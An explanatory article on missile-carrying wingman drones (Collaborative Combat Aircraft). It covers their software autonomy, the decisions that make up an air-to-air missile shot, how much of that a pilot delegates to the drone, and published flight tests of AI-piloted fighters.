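# Autonomy in missile-carrying drones that fly with crewed fighters

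## What are missile-carrying wingman drones, and how do they work with crewed fighters?

A wingman drone is an uncrewed jet built to fly and fight with crewed fighters. A pilot in one of those fighters sends it orders by radio, and its onboard software determines how to carry them out. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The service put two designs into production in June 2026, both able to carry air-to-air missiles, and expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade. Australia, Türkiye, China, Russia and several European countries are developing or testing similar aircraft.

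In the usual plan, the drones fly ahead of the crewed fighter, closer to the enemy. *US Air Force Buys New Generation of Drones* (Weisgerber, 2026) describes how they could search for enemy aircraft in areas thick with surface-to-air missiles, where a crewed jet would run a high risk of being shot down. The fighter's pilot sees what the drones' sensors detect and can order them to fire their missiles. The person who orders a shot may therefore be many miles from the aircraft that fires it, linked only by a radio network, and software on the drone has to do at least some of the work that a pilot on board would have done. The main dispute about these aircraft is how much of that work software should do.

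### Combat beyond visual range

According to FlightGlobal (2026), the first CCAs will initially do little more than fire air-to-air weapons, take tasks from pilots and send back sensor data. Most of this work is part of beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, where the target appears as a symbol on a display, built from radar returns, infrared sensors, intercepted radio emissions and reports from other aircraft.

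The standard American weapon for this is the AIM-120, an active-radar missile, meaning it carries its own small radar. Before launch, the aircraft gives the missile the target's position and course. For most of the flight, the missile uses internal motion sensors to steer towards the point where it should meet the target, and adjusts its course if a friendly aircraft radios corrections. Near the end, it switches on the radar in its nose and homes on whatever that radar finds. Older semi-active missiles have no radar transmitter, so the fighter must keep its own radar pointed at the target until impact. With an active-radar missile, one aircraft can track the target while another fires, so a small drone without a large radar is still a useful shooter.

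Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's orders on when, where and against whom its military may use force. They might allow pilots to attack any aircraft that meets a list of hostile signs, forbid a shot until a controller confirms who the other aircraft is, or permit self-defence only. They matter especially in beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat because pilots cannot identify the other aircraft by sight.

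### Where the idea came from

Drones carried air-to-air missiles long before the term CCA was in use. In December 2002 a US Predator, a slow, remotely controlled propeller drone, fired a small Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25. The Stinger missed and the MiG shot the Predator down. During the 2000s Boeing and Northrop Grumman also flew stealthy, tailless uncrewed jets, the X-45 and X-47, for the American military, but these were demonstrators for bombing and reconnaissance and led to no production aircraft. General Atomics, which makes the Predator, traces its line of uncrewed jets to the armed Avenger of 2008 (*U.S. Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA*, 2026).

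Planners then talked about two different aircraft. A "missile truck" carries as many missiles as possible for other aircraft to aim, and needs little agility or sensing of its own. A "loyal wingman" flies with a particular fighter and does what that fighter's pilot asks, as a junior pilot in a formation would. The US Air Force called its CCAs loyal wingmen, according to the January 2025 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, a briefing for Congress. It also lists the experiments that contributed to the programme. One put AI software into three converted F-16 fighters so that pilots could learn how it behaves. Another produced the XQ-67A, a cheap jet with open software architecture, on which General Atomics based its CCA.

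The Air Force wants these drones partly because its stealth fighters carry few missiles. They hold their weapons inside the fuselage to reduce radar reflections, which limits an F-22 to six AIM-120s and an F-35 to four. Drones would supplement that load, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force conducts first flight of YFQ-42A fighter drone*. Drones could also be less expensive. The rising cost of crewed fighters has shrunk the fleet since the 1990s, and a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to an official estimate reported in the Congressional Research Service's November 2025 update. Operators could also train largely in simulators, so the airframes would fly less and wear out more slowly.

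Officials' main argument for the drones is a possible war with China, whose long-range missiles and air defences threaten both American aircraft and their bases. Losing a drone does not mean losing a pilot. Large numbers of drones also force the enemy to choose which ones to shoot at, an effect that General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force chief of staff, described as early as 2023. This assumes that the drones are dangerous enough to need shooting at, which depends on what they can carry.

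### What the two American aircraft are like

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy flying wing that has flown with the Su-57 fighter, is fairly close to the big, bat-shaped aircraft with a deep weapons bay that the term "missile truck" suggests. The American aircraft do not fit that description.

The smaller of them is Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, which was originally designed as a mock enemy for training pilots. ("F" stands for fighter and "Q" for uncrewed; prototypes have a "Y" in front.) The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* estimates that it is 6.1 metres long, about a third of the length of an F-22, with a wingspan of 5.2 metres and a speed of Mach 0.95, just below the speed of sound. Payload figures are harder to find. The online encyclopedia entry *Anduril YFQ-44* estimates that it carries two AIM-120s and has a maximum take-off weight of 5,000 pounds (about 2,270 kilograms). Those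 two figures are at least plausible together, since two AIM-120s weigh roughly 320 kilograms, a seventh of that total.

General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance is larger than the FQ-44, but the exact difference is not public. Sandboxx reports that its forerunner, the XQ-67A, measures 28.9 by 22 feet (8.8 by 6.7 metres) and takes this as a hint about the FQ-42's size. The most important difference in combat is where the two drones carry their missiles. The FQ-42 has an internal bay and can also carry weapons externally, while the FQ-44 can carry them only under its wings (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Missiles under a wing add drag and reflect radar.

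That makes the official claims about stealth hard to interpret. In May 2025 General David Allvin, then Air Force chief of staff, published a graphic comparing the service's fighters. It listed both drones with a combat radius, the distance an aircraft can fly to do its job and still return, of more than 700 nautical miles (about 1,300 kilometres). Military Times' *Air Force eyes longer range for F-47 as combat edge* (2025) took the graphic to mean stealth comparable to the F-35's, while Defense One (2025) took it to mean "some stealth attributes". The second reading fits the FQ-44 better, at least when it is carrying missiles. Both aircraft look like small jets rather than large stealth drones, and only one can carry its weapons internally. A second batch of designs, Increment 2, may differ considerably in form and price.

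Other countries have made other choices:

- Australia has Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a modular jet that has already fired an AIM-120 in a test.
- Türkiye has Baykar's Kızılelma, a fighter-like drone that has shot down a target aircraft with a radar-guided missile.
- China paraded several types of jet-powered combat drone in Beijing in September 2025, some of them apparently meant for air-to-air fighting.
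- Russia has the Okhotnik, better suited by its size and shape to long-range strike than to escorting fighters.
- In Europe, Britain has unveiled a wingman programme called Storm Fighter, and General Atomics plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

### How many, and at what price

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both American designs in June 2026, four months early. At the time, it planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It did not disclose how many it had ordered. In September, Air Force secretary Troy Meink raised the medium-term goal to at least 500 in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

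The figure of 1,000 aircraft refers to two different things. One is the eventual size of the CCA fleet, based on a 2023 planning assumption of two drones for each of about 500 advanced fighters. The other is the total number of autonomous aircraft that some headlines say will be fielded by 2032. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* breaks that total into 500 CCAs and 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper type intended to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper drone in surveillance and strike. Both targets depend on funding from Congress. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying CCAs and about $1.37 billion for further development. When Meink spoke in September, Congress had passed only a stopgap measure that held spending near the previous year's level until 11 December.

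The price of a single aircraft is classified. A third of the $82.5 million that Weisgerber gives for an F-35 would be about $27 million. An earlier Air Force target was $20 million, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV* (2026). According to AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*, Meink said in September that a Massed Modular Aircraft should cost half as much as a CCA and a tenth as much as a modern stealth fighter. That would put a CCA at about a fifth of the price of a fighter, which is closer to the $20 million figure.

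The argument that drones provide more aircraft and missiles for the same money is stronger if each drone costs a fifth as much as an F-35 rather than a third. If a drone does carry two missiles, then at a third of the price, three drones carry six missiles for the cost of one F-35 carrying four, a modest improvement. At a fifth, the same money buys five drones carrying ten missiles. At either price, the stronger argument for drones is that a commander can send them on missions too dangerous to risk a pilot.

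### How the team is wired together

*Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that developers have concentrated on tablet-like touchscreens in the cockpit, though the best layout is still in dispute. The pilot gives the drone a task instead of flying it directly, and the drone's software works out the turns, climbs and sensor settings. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an FQ-44 in flight this way for the first time. The F-22 is the "threshold platform", the first fighter the Air Force will pair with CCAs. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) lists the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX as later possibilities. The F-47, a crewed fighter still in development, is also to follow.

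Orders travel over a data link, a radio network that aircraft use to exchange sensor data, orders and weapon commands. A wingman drone receives tasks, limits and permission to fire, and sends back its position, fuel state, weapon status and sensor tracks. Fighters have used such networks for decades, but not always the same ones. Link 16, the common NATO network, broadcasts widely enough that an enemy may detect the transmissions. The F-22 and F-35 each received a stealthier link, but the two links could not exchange data with each other. A drone that has to work with several kinds of fighter needs a radio that all of them can use, so the CCA programme includes new data links built to open standards.

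The person controlling a drone does not have to be in a fighter. In early tests, an operator at a ground console gave the orders. In August 2026, five companies brought prototypes of portable command posts for CCAs to an air base in Ohio, according to Air Force Materiel Command (2026). The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to hand control of drones to one another during an operation. This makes oversight more complicated than it is for a crewed fighter, because somebody must always know who controls the drone, and the drone must accept orders only from that person.

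The drones run two layers of software, flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy takes off, lands, holds a course and avoids collisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), mission autonomy takes a basic direction from a person and works out the complex actions needed to carry it out. If a pilot ordered a drone to screen the left side of the formation, mission autonomy would choose where to fly, where to point the sensors and how to respond when a new aircraft appeared, and flight autonomy would move the control surfaces to follow the chosen path. FlightGlobal lists targeting and the use of air-to-air weapons among the mission software's tasks. An error in either layer can cause a crash, but nearly everything contentious about these drones concerns mission autonomy, because an error there can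 also send a missile into the wrong aircraft.

The Air Force can buy the mission layer separately from the aircraft, and does, because it owns the interface between them, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A-GRA is a technical standard that every supplier of mission software and every CCA must meet, somewhat as an app and a phone must both follow the rules of the phone's operating system. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the purpose is to prevent "vendor lock", in which one company controls the whole weapon and so every later change to it. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program flew on the General Atomics aircraft, and Hivemind, from the start-up Shield AI, flew on Anduril's. Both software firms told FlightGlobal that their product would run on either aircraft.

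Six companies now hold contracts that let them compete to supply mission software over six years. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won the first funded round, and the Air Force intends to choose a main supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful to its operators. This competition should improve the software quickly. It also means that the same airframe could behave differently after a software change, so experience with one combination of aircraft and software will not automatically apply to another.

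### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about such weapons relies on three phrases that describe a person's role in the "loop". The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; fighter pilots know a version of it as observe, orient, decide and act. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine attacks without anyone's approval, and nobody can intervene.

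A missile shot involves many decisions, and the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" don't specify which decision they describe. Suppose a pilot orders a drone to attack a group of four enemy fighters. The drone decides which to shoot at first, moves into position and fires when the odds look best. The pilot was in the loop for the choice of the group, and perhaps on the loop or out of it for everything after. Two people could describe this engagement with different phrases and both be right. US policy avoids some of the confusion by classifying weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

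The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" also don't indicate the quality of the human's involvement. A pilot is in the loop whether they study a track for a minute or tap "approve" after two seconds, based only on the software's summary. Being on the loop requires a working data link. If jamming cuts it, the human is out of the loop, even though nobody has changed the software or the orders.

Official descriptions are no more precise. Meink speaks of "autonomous fighters", while his service's contract announcement calls the same aircraft "semi-autonomous", and the Congressional Research Service writes only that humans will be "involved in their operation". Even in a crewed fighter, the pilot does not always control an attack to the end. Once an AIM-120 missile, which American pilots have flown with since 1991, turns on its radar, it homes on what it finds without further human approval.

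## Which decisions make up a missile shot, and which can a machine take?

An air-to-air missile shot involves about a dozen decisions, and pressing the fire button is only one of them. Before launch, the pilot and the aircraft's computers have to find the other aircraft, work out what it is, decide whether the rules allow an attack, choose it over other possible targets and get within missile range. After launch, they have to guide the missile, call off the attack if something changes, and judge whether it worked. Military writers usually call this the "kill chain", though a more neutral name is the engagement sequence.

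Each step of a missile shot should be considered separately, because a machine may be good at one and bad at the next. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for military AI in general, because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. The tasks they list for a wingman drone include identifying targets, selecting them, deciding when to release weapons and assessing the damage, and they expect each to raise its own legal and ethical problems. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* similarly divides combat at sea into distinct functions and matches AI techniques to each.

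### Finding and identifying the other aircraft

Detection comes first. A radar receives echoes from aircraft but also from birds, weather and the ground, and its computer reports only those that exceed a threshold. If engineers set the threshold too high, the radar misses distant or stealthy aircraft, which may fire first, but if they set it too low, the display fills with false alarms. Radars in crewed fighters have done this step automatically for decades.

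Tracking joins successive detections into one moving object with a position, course and speed. The computer predicts where the object should be at the next sweep and looks for a detection nearby. Modern fighters do this automatically too, and merge their own tracks with those that other aircraft send over the data link. A tracking mistake may cause harm several steps later. When two aircraft cross or fly close together, the computer can swap their tracks. If a pilot has already labelled one of them hostile, the label then moves to the wrong aircraft.

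Identification means deciding whether the track is, for example, a friendly fighter, an enemy bomber or an airliner. A fighter can transmit a coded radio signal that makes friendly transponders reply, though a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply. Radar can sometimes reveal an aircraft's type from the way its spinning engine blades alter the echo. The aircraft's radio emissions, the airfield it came from and its distance from civil air routes give further clues. Onboard computers gather this evidence and may suggest a label, and pilots or controllers decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Each kind of evidence can fail or mislead, and a mistake can kill a friendly crew or airline passengers.

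After identifying an aircraft, a pilot must still establish whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Declaring a track hostile means applying those rules to the facts. An enemy transport plane flying home may be off limits even when its identity is clear. An unknown aircraft that has just launched a missile may qualify as hostile immediately. Whoever makes the declaration must know the current rules, the borders and the protected air corridors, and often needs confirmation from a controller who can see more of the airspace. Software could check simple written criteria, such as whether a track took off from a particular airfield, but in crewed air combat people make the declaration. A wrong declaration can lead to an attack on an aircraft that should have been safe.

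### Choosing a target, a shooter and a position

Target selection means choosing which hostile aircraft to attack. The choice depends on which of them poses the greatest danger, whom they are approaching, and how much fuel and how many missiles the formation has left. A fighter's computer can rank tracks by distance and closing speed, and the pilot or formation leader picks from the list. How safely a machine can select targets depends heavily on who identified the aircraft, and how well. When all of them are hostile, a poor choice gives up a tactical advantage, because the missile goes to a lesser threat while the greater one is free to fire. But the same ranking can also lead the formation to shoot down an airliner that was misidentified as hostile.

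Next, someone has to assign each target a shooter and a number of missiles. Formation leaders usually do this with a scheme learned beforehand, such as the left-hand aircraft taking the left-hand target, and data links show who is aiming at whom. The most typical error is that two aircraft fire at the same enemy while another gets through. A drone that carries only two missiles can make this error at most twice before it runs out.

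Suppose each of two missiles has an independent 60% chance of destroying its target. Firing both at one aircraft destroys it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Firing one at each of two aircraft destroys at least one 84% of the time, but both only 36% of the time. Software can calculate these odds instantly for a large formation, but it can't calculate whether the commander needs one particular bomber stopped or would be content with any of the enemy aircraft. A person has to supply that preference, either during the fight or in advance.

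The shooter then manoeuvres into position. A missile released from a high, fast aircraft starts with more energy and flies further, so pilots climb and accelerate before they fire, while keeping the target within their radar's field of view. A fighter pilot does this by hand, using cues on the display, while software chooses the path for a wingman drone. Manoeuvring is one of the easier steps to hand over to a machine. A bad path can be expensive, because it can waste the shot or carry the drone into range of enemy missiles, but the drone has no crew to lose and can often correct its course.

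### Estimating the chance of a hit

Before firing, the pilot needs to know whether the missile can reach the target. A crewed fighter's computer calculates this continuously and displays the result as a launch zone. *Poker* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes the zone's typical limits. The outer limit is the greatest distance at which the missile could reach a target that doesn't try to escape. Within the no-escape zone, which is closer in, the missile should hit even a target that turns and runs, although countermeasures may still save the target. Below a minimum distance, the warhead's fuze has no time to arm.

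Some launch-zone software simulates missile flights repeatedly during the engagement. More commonly, engineers run the simulations beforehand and store the results in a table, and the aircraft's computer interpolates between the entries. Either way, the pilot sees boundaries, including the outer limit and the edge of the no-escape zone. These two may be tens of kilometres apart. Between them a hit is possible but uncertain, and the boundaries give the pilot little help in deciding when to fire.

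Dantas and colleagues, a Brazilian team that includes air force researchers, tried to fill the gap with a model that estimates the probability of a kill as a percentage. They built the model, called PoKER ("Probability of Kill Estimation Rate"), in three stages.

The researchers began by simulating 10 million launches of a radar-guided missile, which took about 40 days on one computer. They varied eleven quantities from launch to launch, including the altitude and speed of both aircraft, the target's direction of flight and the distance between them, which ranged from 5 to 45 nautical miles (about 9 to 83 kilometres). They also varied how long the target waited before reacting with a turn, and how far and how hard it turned. For each launch, the simulator recorded the miss distance, which is the closest the missile came to the target.

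They then converted each miss distance into a probability of destroying the target. An air-to-air missile does not have to strike its target, because its warhead explodes nearby and throws out fragments, which in this model were 1,909 small steel balls. The further away the explosion, the fewer fragments hit. To keep this stage simple, the team assumed the same missile speed, target speed and angle of approach for every explosion, so the probability depended only on miss distance.

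In the last stage they trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict the probability directly from the conditions at launch and the target's reaction. A neural network did best on launches held back from training, with an average error of 2.33 percentage points, against 5.04 for a method that combines many decision trees and 11.52 for a simpler curve-fitting method. The network took less than seven seconds to make predictions for the entire test set, so it should be fast enough to use in flight.

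The 2.33-point average error measures only how closely the network copies the team's own simulator. The team did not compare the results with real missile launches. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 7.2 points. The gap between the two figures suggests that most predictions were very close and some were far off.

The network also needs inputs for how long the target will wait before reacting and how far it will turn. In the test it received the simulator's values, but in combat a pilot or a drone would have to estimate them. Dantas and colleagues propose assuming that the target turns away from the shooter, with about 5% random variation, and that it reacts after 15 to 30 seconds, depending on which way it is facing. Military experts helped choose these assumptions and other experts judged them plausible, but an enemy who knew about them could behave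 differently.

The team acknowledges other limits. The simulated aircraft behave in idealised ways, the model leaves out weather and worn components, and the team leaves the effects of electronic warfare to later work. Because the missile model is secret, outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results. For future versions, the team recommends using data from real training launches and simulations with human participants.

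Even so, such an estimate of hit probability makes it technically easy to delegate the decision of when to launch. A pilot could approve a target and tell the drone to fire once the probability passes 70%, and the software would probably monitor it more steadily than a busy human could. But the probability of a hit has no bearing on whether the target is the right one. An airliner flying straight on because its crew doesn't know a missile is coming would be easier to hit than an alert enemy fighter.

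### Releasing the missile, and what happens afterwards

The person with release authority orders the shot. In a crewed fighter, the pilot arms the weapon and presses a button, and the aircraft's computer checks that the missile is ready before releasing it. Every step before the release is reversible. A mistaken release can cause an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against someone whom commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

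Authorisation depends on the pilot and the software having already concluded that the track is accurate, the identification is sound, the target is hostile and the shot is likely to succeed. A pilot who took all of these conclusions from the software has little basis for withholding approval. Wood and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that recommend targets. People tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, and the way a display frames a choice can influence the answer even when the human formally makes the whole decision.

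Once the missile is flying, guidance is mostly automatic. The shooter only has to decide how long to keep tracking the target and sending the missile corrections. A pilot who turns away early is safer, but leaves the missile flying towards an older prediction of where the target will be. If that prediction is poor, the missile's own radar may search empty sky or, worse, pick up a different aircraft. A drone could reasonably hold its course for longer, since it has no crew to protect.

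New information may also arrive in flight, such as a late transponder reply or a controller's warning that a friendly aircraft has strayed into the area, and somebody then has to decide whether to continue. Cancelling before launch loses little beyond the opportunity to shoot. After launch, the shooter can stop sending corrections, but that does not reliably stop the missile, which may fly on to the predicted meeting point and search there. Software could monitor for such information and raise an alarm faster than a person. If it could also cancel the shot, a false alarm would spare an enemy who might shoot back.

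The last step is to assess the result. When a track disappears from the radar, the aircraft may have been destroyed, or it may have dived or turned side-on, which makes it harder for radar to detect. Pilots combine the radar picture with the missile's expected arrival time and reports from others. A wrong assessment either leaves a live enemy in the fight or leads them to fire another missile at an aircraft they have already destroyed.

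### How much time there is

A simple example, using assumed round numbers, shows how quickly all this happens. Two sides fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, so the gap closes at 600 metres per second. The drone or its crewed fighter first tracks an enemy at 100 kilometres, and the drone fires at 60 kilometres. Its missile averages 1,000 metres per second.

- Time from first track to launch: (100 km − 60 km) ÷ 600 m/s ≈ 67 seconds
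- Time from launch to impact: 60 km ÷ (1,000 + 300) m/s ≈ 46 seconds

The whole engagement lasts under two minutes. The 67 seconds before launch must cover identification, the hostile declaration, target selection, shooter assignment, the manoeuvre and authorisation. Suppose the computers need 10 seconds to establish the track, the pilot takes 20 to identify it, a controller takes 10 to confirm the identification, and the drone takes 15 to get into position. If none of these steps overlap, 12 seconds remain to choose the target and approve the shot. The drone could save some time by manoeuvring while the pilot waits for the controller, but a pilot with several drones would have to divide the same time among them.

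Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the time available to decide. With the two sides closing at 600 metres per second, only 33 seconds remain before launch if jamming or stealth delays the first track until 80 kilometres. Without that delay, holding fire until 40 kilometres gives the pilot 100 seconds to decide and the missile a better chance of hitting, but it also gives the enemy longer to fire first.

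The chance to intervene shrinks quickly after launch. If the missile turns on its own radar 15 kilometres from the target, it does so about 35 seconds after launch and can home without the shooter's help for the remaining 12 seconds or so. If the shooter and the target have both kept flying straight ahead, they are 32 kilometres apart when the missile reaches the target.

The same arithmetic explains why PoKER's estimate depends so much on the target's reaction. If the turn takes no time and the missile keeps up its average speed, the missile has to fly 60 kilometres to catch a target that turns and flees 30 seconds after launch. That distance rises to about 73 kilometres if the target flees after 15 seconds, and about 86 if it flees at once. Real missiles burn their fuel early and then slow down, so the longer chases may well fail.

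Software can rank targets, match shooters to them and recalculate launch zones in a small fraction of these times, so most of the 67 seconds would go to human judgement and flying. Wood and colleagues warn that people may begin to see the human as a bottleneck in such fights, which would create pressure to reduce what the human does. That pressure would be strongest in the steps that take people longest, identification and the hostile declaration. An error in either step can put a missile into a friendly or civilian aircraft.

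### A ladder of delegation

An air force can respond to the lack of time by letting the pilot approve more with a single order. The table lists five arrangements, from least to most delegation.

| Arrangement | What the pilot decides | What the drone decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered shot | The target and the moment of each launch | How to fly and carry out the order |
| Named target | Which aircraft to attack | When to fire at it |
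| Named flight | Which enemy formation to attack | Which of its aircraft to shoot at, in what order and when |
| Named area | A place, a class of target and usually a time limit | Which aircraft belong to that class, which to attack and when |
| Drone alone | Nothing about the particular attack | Whether to attack at all, whom and when |

When the pilot names a target instead of ordering the shot, the drone chooses when to fire, and the pilot no longer gets a final check before launch. The drone might wait 40 seconds for better odds, and the situation could change in that time, so the order should expire quickly or the pilot should be able to cancel it. PoKER and similar models address the choice of when to fire, so the technical case for delegating it is comparatively good.

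When the pilot approves an attack on a named flight, a person has still judged that particular group hostile. The drone decides how to distribute the missiles among the aircraft in the group, which is largely arithmetic. The main new risk is that the group changes. Another aircraft may join it, or may cross its path and have its sensor track swapped with that of a member. The drone would then have to recognise that the newcomer was not part of the group the pilot approved.

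Approving an attack within a named area leaves much more to the software. The pilot may give approval before the target has appeared, so the software has to identify the target and apply the order's criteria for what counts as hostile. US policy draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons at roughly this point.

Some weapons used outside air combat already choose targets within limits that people set beforehand. Wood and colleagues mention long-range anti-ship missiles that can select particular vessels in a group, which resembles the named-flight arrangement, and anti-radar weapons such as Israel's Harpy, which are closer to a named area. The comparison with air combat is limited. An anti-radar weapon homes on a transmission that helps identify its target, and ships move slowly enough for a planner to know roughly which ones are nearby. In the air, friendly fighters, enemy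 fighters and airliners can cross the same patch of sky within a minute and may all appear as similar tracks.

The order's limits matter as well as its place in the table. An order to attack any fighter in a small patch of empty ocean for the next 30 seconds could carry less risk than an order to attack one named aircraft at any time in the next ten minutes near a busy air route. Two air forces could therefore both say their drones attack "within human-set limits" while taking very different risks.

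### Where US officials say practice stands

American officials describe an arrangement near the top of the table. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's fighter units, said at a 2026 aerospace conference in San Diego that a Pentagon directive requires humans to stay in control of lethal decisions (Aerospace America, 2026). In practice, software can help to identify threats and recommend engagements, while operators confirm that the target is hostile and authorise the release of weapons. Major Trent McMullen, a test pilot, said at the same event that his team applies this principle in flight, where its AI programs must request permission before they take even a simulated shot.

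This division leaves two of the most important decisions, the hostile declaration and the release, to a person. But that person may be checking a conclusion that the software reached first, which carries the risks of misplaced trust that Wood and colleagues describe. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, described the problem from the pilot's side in a December 2026 speech. Trevithick reports that Cropsey spoke of an individual "responsible for making lethal decisions" who receives data from a huge number of sensors, and that he wants that person's choices to be simple and largely intuitive. Simple choices are quicker to make, but they are simple because software has already sorted the evidence and left most of it off the screen.

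In July 2026, the Air Force made a firmer promise about release, stating that its drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator" (DVIDS, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the drones can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

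The two statements are compatible if the pilot orders the shot and the drone handles the mechanics. They also allow looser arrangements, because "parameters" could mean one target and a minimum hit probability, or an area and a type of aircraft. The promise clearly excludes a drone that decides alone. Whether it also excludes an order that names only an area and a type of aircraft depends on whether the Air Force would count such an order as a decision to release a weapon.

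The test was more modest than the announcement suggests. An Anduril YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a simulated target. According to the company's account in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), its software took in a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired as directed. That fits an ordered shot, or possibly a named target if the software chose the exact moment. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the software sought out the target and locked on before a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. Anduril's account does not go that far, since software that takes in a track has not necessarily found or identified anything. Because the target was simulated, the software also had no chance to confuse an enemy with a friend.

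The October flight, in which an F-22 pilot commanded the same type of drone, is harder to classify. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directions, and the onboard software interpreted them and carried out simulated combat tasks. A high-level direction could be an order to attack one particular aircraft or to clear a stretch of sky. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force has not disclosed which tasks the drone performed.

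## What have these drones and their software done in flight?

Air forces have mostly tested the parts of a drone engagement separately. AI software has manoeuvred fighters against real opponents, but with a pilot in the cockpit ready to take over and no weapons fired. Wingman drones have fired real missiles, but both American shots were at simulated targets. No published test has involved a drone deciding by itself that an unknown aircraft was an enemy and attacking it.

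Nearly all the evidence comes from the air forces and companies that ran the tests. They announce successes, usually in a page or two, and seldom publish failed attempts, scores or the exact orders pilots gave.

### The first dogfights

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more experimental research, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program, from a small company named Heron Systems, then won all five simulator fights against an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. It had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which software plays a huge number of practice rounds and is gradually adjusted towards actions that earn higher scores.

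The contest suited the software. The only weapon was the gun, so the fights took place at close range, and the simulator continuously gave the program its opponent's exact position and speed, which no real sensor can do. The program also flew head-on at the pilot and fired at very short distances, a tactic that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. It decided when to shoot without human approval, but its only opponent was always an enemy, so it never had to decide whether to attack.

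DARPA then tested such software in a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The X-62A is an F-16 that engineers rebuilt decades ago so that its computers could imitate the handling of other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 flights under the control of AI agents, programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software in that time. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour (about 1,900 kilometres an hour).

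Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off. The Air Force said they never had to do so during the dogfights, and that the software followed the training rules. The Air Force did not say which aircraft won. According to DARPA (2026), the flights proved that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. The flights support that claim as far as flying the aircraft is concerned, but the X-62A had no radar, so the AI relied on information from outside the aircraft to locate the F-16. The testers had also again chosen the AI's opponent.

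### Software that fights at longer range

AI-flown mock dogfights have since become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next step is combat beyond visual range. In a dogfight, the opponent is close and the difficulty is mainly geometry and timing. At 60 or 80 kilometres, the software has to work from sensor data that may be late, incomplete or false, and guess what the other pilot intends. It usually also has to coordinate with friendly aircraft.

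The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence software company Helsing tested Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter in 2025. In three flights between 28 May and 3 June, the pilot handed control to Centaur, which flew the manoeuvres of a beyond-visual-range fight and signalled when the pilot should fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, which Centaur tracked using data from the Gripen E's sensors.

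Centaur did all the manoeuvring and advised the pilot when to fire. The pilot kept the decision to fire, and the aircraft launched no missiles. The companies called the trials a success but published no score comparing Centaur's fighting with a human pilot's.

The X-62A took a similar step in April 2026, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that an AI agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. In an intercept, an aircraft flies to a position from which it could inspect or attack another. The target was a T-38, a crewed training jet. The X-62A tracked it with the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects an aircraft's heat and emits nothing that could warn the target.

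The pod detected and tracked the T-38, and the AI agent used the pod's data to steer. Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod, said that earlier autonomy tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. The difference matters because a real infrared sensor can lose a target against cloud or the sun, and it measures direction much better than distance. An agent that learned to fight with perfect information might cope badly with these limits.

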